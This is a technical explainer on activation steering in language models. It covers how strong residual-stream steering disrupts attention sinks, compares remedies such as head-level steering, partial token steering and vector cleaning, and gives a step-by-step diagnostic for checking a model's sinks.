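The sink should stay unsteered or receive only a fixed-length vector. Per-token scaling would fill the sink's value with v, and the restored attention would then spread v through the text. A useful control would give the recovered attention to a random ordinary token instead of the sink. If that helped as much, the benefit would come from concentrating attention rather than from the sink in particular.

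Restored attention combined with steered values also never occurs in training, so restoring attention might itself do some harm. This harm seems to be small at ordinary strengths, given how well refusal steering worked with frozen attention. It could be larger at high strengths, and the share recovered would then underestimate the damage from the attention changes.

The reverse experiment, which runs an unsteered model with the steered model's attention weights, is also needed. Strong steering might damage both attention and values, with either kind of damage enough to ruin the output. Restoring attention alone would then recover almost nothing, and the damage to attention would wrongly look harmless. The reverse experiment would reveal this mistake, because the steered attention weights would ruin the unsteered model's predictions.

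## How can one steer strongly and keep the sink intact?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a remedy preserves attention sinks under strong residual-stream steering. Several remedies reduce the damage to a model's text, and the best supported are steering a few attention heads and steering only some of the tokens. There is also good evidence for cleaning a vector with SKOP or by removing sharp directions, both described earlier. Given the mechanism, leaving the first token unsteered and removing massive channels should help, but hardly anyone has tested them. Restoring each token's original length is a common precaution, but it does not protect the sink.

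### Steering a few heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce a persona, such as a humorous or evil one. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each attention head's output and scored the head by how much it contributed to the vector of its whole attention block. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B and three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B stood out for all six personas.

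They then compared steering those heads with steering the residual stream. GPT-4.1-mini graded answers from 0 to 100 for persona and for coherence, and a method's score was the highest average persona grade it could reach with coherence of at least 80. Steering the three heads scored highest in 20 of 24 conditions. When the goal was to make Qwen humorous, steering the heads scored 60.7, against 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block, a common place to steer. In three of the four exceptions, the goal was to make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

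All these methods steered only the answer tokens, so the first token's key and value stayed intact. Residual-stream steering still ruined coherence, which means protecting the sink token is not enough.

The steered heads also write into the residual stream, so a large enough addition would change the direction of later queries, as any other vector would. Izawa and colleagues argue that head steering works better because it amplifies less material unrelated to the persona. Three heads can also reach at most 384 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. A vector measured at a head's output can't pick up the massive values in the residual stream, so this method should avoid one source of false sinks. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, several layers contained such heads, so three heads may not always be enough.

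### Steering fewer tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random whether to steer each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxic text. Steering 70 per cent kept over 75 per cent of the effect on fear and sadness. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which partly offsets the reduction in total steering.

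Later that year, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, chose the tokens deliberately. Their simpler method steers the tokens that are least aligned with the target behaviour. The other also remembers whether recent tokens fell short:

probability of steering = p₀ + a · (current shortfall) + b · (running average of shortfalls)

The result is limited to between 0 and 1, and p₀ is set so that the method steers a chosen share of tokens. When it steered about half of the tokens, the method with memory kept 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect on fear and sadness. In the table, steering every token away from toxicity in Gemma 2 2B raises the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 41.2.

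| Tokens steered | Random choice | Least aligned | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Steering a random half of the tokens raised perplexity about 40 per cent as much as full steering did, while steering half of them with the memory method raised it only 5 per cent as much.

An unsteered token keeps its own query, so it should still attend to the sink, and later tokens can still read its key and value. Steered tokens don't have this protection. The turning of queries doesn't explain why choosing which tokens to steer deliberately works better than choosing them at random. By the earlier formula, a vector turns the least aligned tokens furthest, so steering those tokens should disturb attention more. The benefit of choosing deliberately may come from not pushing tokens that already show the behaviour.

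### Choosing a strength by what the model loses

Whatever else one does, one still has to choose a strength. The behaviour-capability frontiers that Raj published in November 2026 offer a way to do it by measurement:

1. Build a vector for each behaviour at every layer, and pick the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
2. At that layer, try nine values of α from −2 to 2 and measure the change in accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.
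3. Keep a value only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval stays within a budget ε on all three.
4. Of the values that remain, take the one with the largest behavioural gain, fix it, and test it on new questions.

In symbols, the chosen α has the largest gain subject to

lowest of the three lower bounds on accuracy change ≥ −ε

Raj applied this to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours and both directions of steering, giving 56 cases for each budget. With a budget of one percentage point, no nonzero value qualified in 32 cases. In the other 24, the chosen setting still shifted the behaviour on new questions in 23 cases, but also stayed within the budget in only 9. With a budget of five points, every case had a usable setting, and 43 of the 56 (76.8 per cent) met both conditions on new questions, barely more than the 72.7 per cent at three points.

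The three benchmarks missed some of the damage. At the three-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and the loss tended to rise more in cases with higher relative strength (a rank correlation of 0.82). Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 per cent of normal for five of their six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Adding text loss and freely written answers to the protected measures would therefore be sensible. Such a frontier can reveal damage from a lost sink, but can't show that the sink is the cause.

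### Measuring strength against ordinary tokens

A relative strength is only as good as the length it refers to. The first token can double the average length in a short text, so the median length m of ordinary tokens is a safer reference. For a relative strength r, the multiplier is then

α = r · m / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector. This prevents accidental overdoses at ordinary tokens, and because the added length is the same everywhere, it also avoids the very long additions that per-token scaling makes at the sink.

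One reference length suits most of the models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. In their instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of the hidden states at generated tokens had a standard deviation of 11 to 16 per cent of the mean. The figure was 21 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 90 per cent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A fixed vector would be far stronger at some tokens than at others in that base model. For such a model, one could scale the vector to each token but cap the added length at r times m, so that it is r times ‖h‖ or r times m, whichever is smaller, though nobody seems to have tried this.

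### Leaving the first token unsteered

Skipping the first token when steering keeps per-token scaling from filling the sink's stored key and value with the steering vector. It also keeps steering in the first few layers from weakening the massive activations before they form. With a fixed-length vector in the middle layers, skipping the first token should change almost nothing.

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of leaving the sink token unsteered. Doing so probably weakens steering only slightly, since Raj and, separately, Izawa and colleagues started steering where the answer begins, and their vectors still worked.

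In some models, steering should skip other tokens as well as the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance of a model's activations lies along a single direction. Massive activations can push this share close to 100 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position reduced it from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen2.5 7B it was still 99.7 per cent. Other tokens in Qwen must therefore carry massive activations too, and code that skips only the first position would still steer them. A safer rule is to run the prompt once without steering, find every token whose vector in the middle layers is at least, say, five times the median length, and skip all of them.

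If other text comes before BOS, it is best to leave both BOS and the first position unsteered, since the swap experiment in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found sinks at both. Omitting BOS from the input is risky because it can eliminate the sink, as it did for Barbero and colleagues.

### Removing massive channels from the vector

A steering vector that has picked up massive channels gives every steered token part of the sink's key. Setting those entries to zero prevents this. A slightly more thorough version removes the sink's whole direction:

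v′ = v − (v · b) b

Here b is the first token's residual-stream vector, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example, the contaminated vector v had a cosine of 0.5 with the sink. Replacing it with a v′ of the same length would raise the sink mass at a relative strength of 1 from 0.28 to 0.74.

Removing two or three channels from a steering vector should weaken the intended effect only slightly. Cheng and colleagues zeroed up to 85 to 96 per cent of the entries in their refusal vectors, depending on the vector, and kept most of the steering performance. But if a massive channel were among the few entries that matter, removing it would weaken the effect more.

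An experiment with a related intervention shows that a sink depends heavily on its direction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a Llama-based model that transcribes speech from sound and video. Rotating the model's sink tokens away from the direction of BOS removed both their massive activations and the attention they received.

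Steering vectors built from sparse autoencoders may need the same cleaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Eshraghi and colleagues built their steering vectors from such features. Delisle and Tan found that in each of ten models, 38 to 106 features partly overlapped with the dominant direction. These were only about 1 per cent of all features, but in the worst-affected models they filled most of the top places when features were ranked by importance. A vector built from features chosen from such a ranking could easily be contaminated.

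To fix this, they removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back unchanged afterwards. In the affected models, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's output then did up to 44 per cent less harm. This suggests that the massive part of an activation is best left unchanged, although the experiment did not involve steering.

### Restoring each token's length

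Some steering methods rescale each token after adding the vector, so that it keeps its original length:

h_new = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, made the case for this in December 2025. Their method, CREST, makes reasoning models double back less often. At the end of each reasoning step, it takes the output x of selected heads, removes the part along a direction v of length 1, and restores the length:

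x_new = ‖x‖ · (x − (x · v) v) / ‖x − (x · v) v‖

Their main reason was practical, since this leaves no steering strength to tune. They also argued that activation outliers make activation lengths very unstable, and that keeping each length fixed prevents large swings and makes steering more stable.

CREST raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500 from 91.6 to 92.4 per cent while using 34 per cent fewer tokens. However, these results are for the whole method, including the choice of heads (about 38 per cent of them worked best). The outlier argument also applies only loosely, because massive activations occur in the residual stream rather than in the outputs of heads, and removing a direction can only shorten x. With a cosine of 0.5 between x and v, it shortens x by only 13 per cent.

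Restoring a steered token's original length in the residual stream can't protect the sink in the next attention block. RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so the block receives the same vector either way. In the 100-token example with g = 0 and a relative strength of 1, the sink mass falls from 0.97 to 0.74 with or without the rescaling. The rescaling does prevent dilution. Without it, a steered token would be about 40 per cent longer, and later blocks would have less influence on it.

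Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, published in June 2026, suggest that this dilution is sometimes useful. When they added a fixed-length vector, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. But when they turned every token to the same cosine with the steering direction, strict length preservation raised perplexity much more at high strengths than plain addition did. It also lowered MMLU scores more. They measured outputs but not attention, so it's unclear why length mattered in only one comparison.

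The next table shows how direction and length each affected perplexity. The perplexity columns give multiples of the unsteered value, and the last column gives the average gain on the target behaviour. The relative strengths assume the vector starts at right angles to the token.

| Cosine with steering direction | Relative strength | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Gain in points, original length |
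|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

Rotating the token vectors did far more damage than any change in their length. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by 89, and lengthening the vectors reduced it by less than a factor of two. Raising the cosine beyond 0.3 also added very little of the target behaviour.

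Preserving length is not enough by itself. As described earlier, equal-angle rotation raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the lengths, even though both methods preserve length and were compared at the same average alignment.

In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva fixed each token vector's length and its cosine with the steering direction, and rotated only the component perpendicular to that direction. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 to 23 per cent. Eshraghi and colleagues preserved vector length in all their experiments, but perplexity still rose sharply when they steered every token.

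Attention sinks also depend on direction. Liu and colleagues found that BOS keys have small norms, so a query that rotates away from the BOS key stops matching it, whatever the query's norm. Nobody has shown that this caused the rise in perplexity, because rotating a token's activation changes more than its query.

### How to check a model's sinks

Someone with access to a model's activations can tell which of these failures is happening. Fast attention code usually doesn't return the attention weights, so they need a slower version that does.

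1. Take about 50 texts of equal length, with BOS in place, and run them without steering. Note which heads are sink heads and which channels are massive.
2. Run the same texts with the steering vector at relative strengths from 0.1 to 10.
3. At every layer, record the sink mass of each sink head and the entropy of each row of attention weights, −Σ a_j ln a_j, leaving out the first token's own row. Record the massive channels at the first token and at ordinary tokens, and the loss on the text.
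4. Compare the first token's whole vector with its unsteered version, because per-token scaling can turn it without changing its massive channels much.
5. Repeat the runs with several random vectors of the same length.
6. For each quantity, find the lowest strength at which it leaves the range it had across the unsteered texts.

Every run must use the same texts, since attention depends on the words and how many there are. It's also important to examine each head, not just the average across heads. The readings in the table are deduced from the mechanism.

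| Sink mass | Row entropy | Massive channels | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | No change | Queries turn away from the sink | Lower strength, fewer tokens |
| Falls | Rises | Shrink at the first token | Early steering weakens the sink | Skip the first token or steer later |
| Falls | Rises | Grow at ordinary tokens | False sinks or a contaminated vector | Remove massive channels |
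| Falls | Stays low | No change | Another token captures the attention | Clean the vector |
| Steady or rises | Falls | No change | Attention collapses onto the sink | Clean the vector |
| Steady | Steady | No change, but loss rises | Values, feed-forward blocks or the vector itself | Lower strength, selected heads |

If the massive channels are steady but the first token's vector has changed direction, per-token scaling is the likely cause, and steering every token except the first should help.

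The random vectors separate the effect of a steering vector's length from the effect of its content. A random vector turns ordinary tokens about as far as an unrelated steering vector does, but usually has no special match with the sink's key. If both kinds disturb the sink at about the same strength, the turning itself is the cause and cleaning the vector won't help. If the steering vector disturbs the sink at a much lower strength, something in its content is the cause. Random vectors make a good control because, in Raj's results, they produced almost none of the intended behaviour at equal length, with an average gain of about 0.001, against 0.124 for the real vectors.

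The order in which the quantities change can also help show whether lost sinks caused the damage. If the loss starts to rise at a relative strength of 0.3 and the sink mass stays steady until 1, lost sinks can't have caused the early damage. If the sink mass falls first, they might have, and the restoration test described earlier would be worth running.
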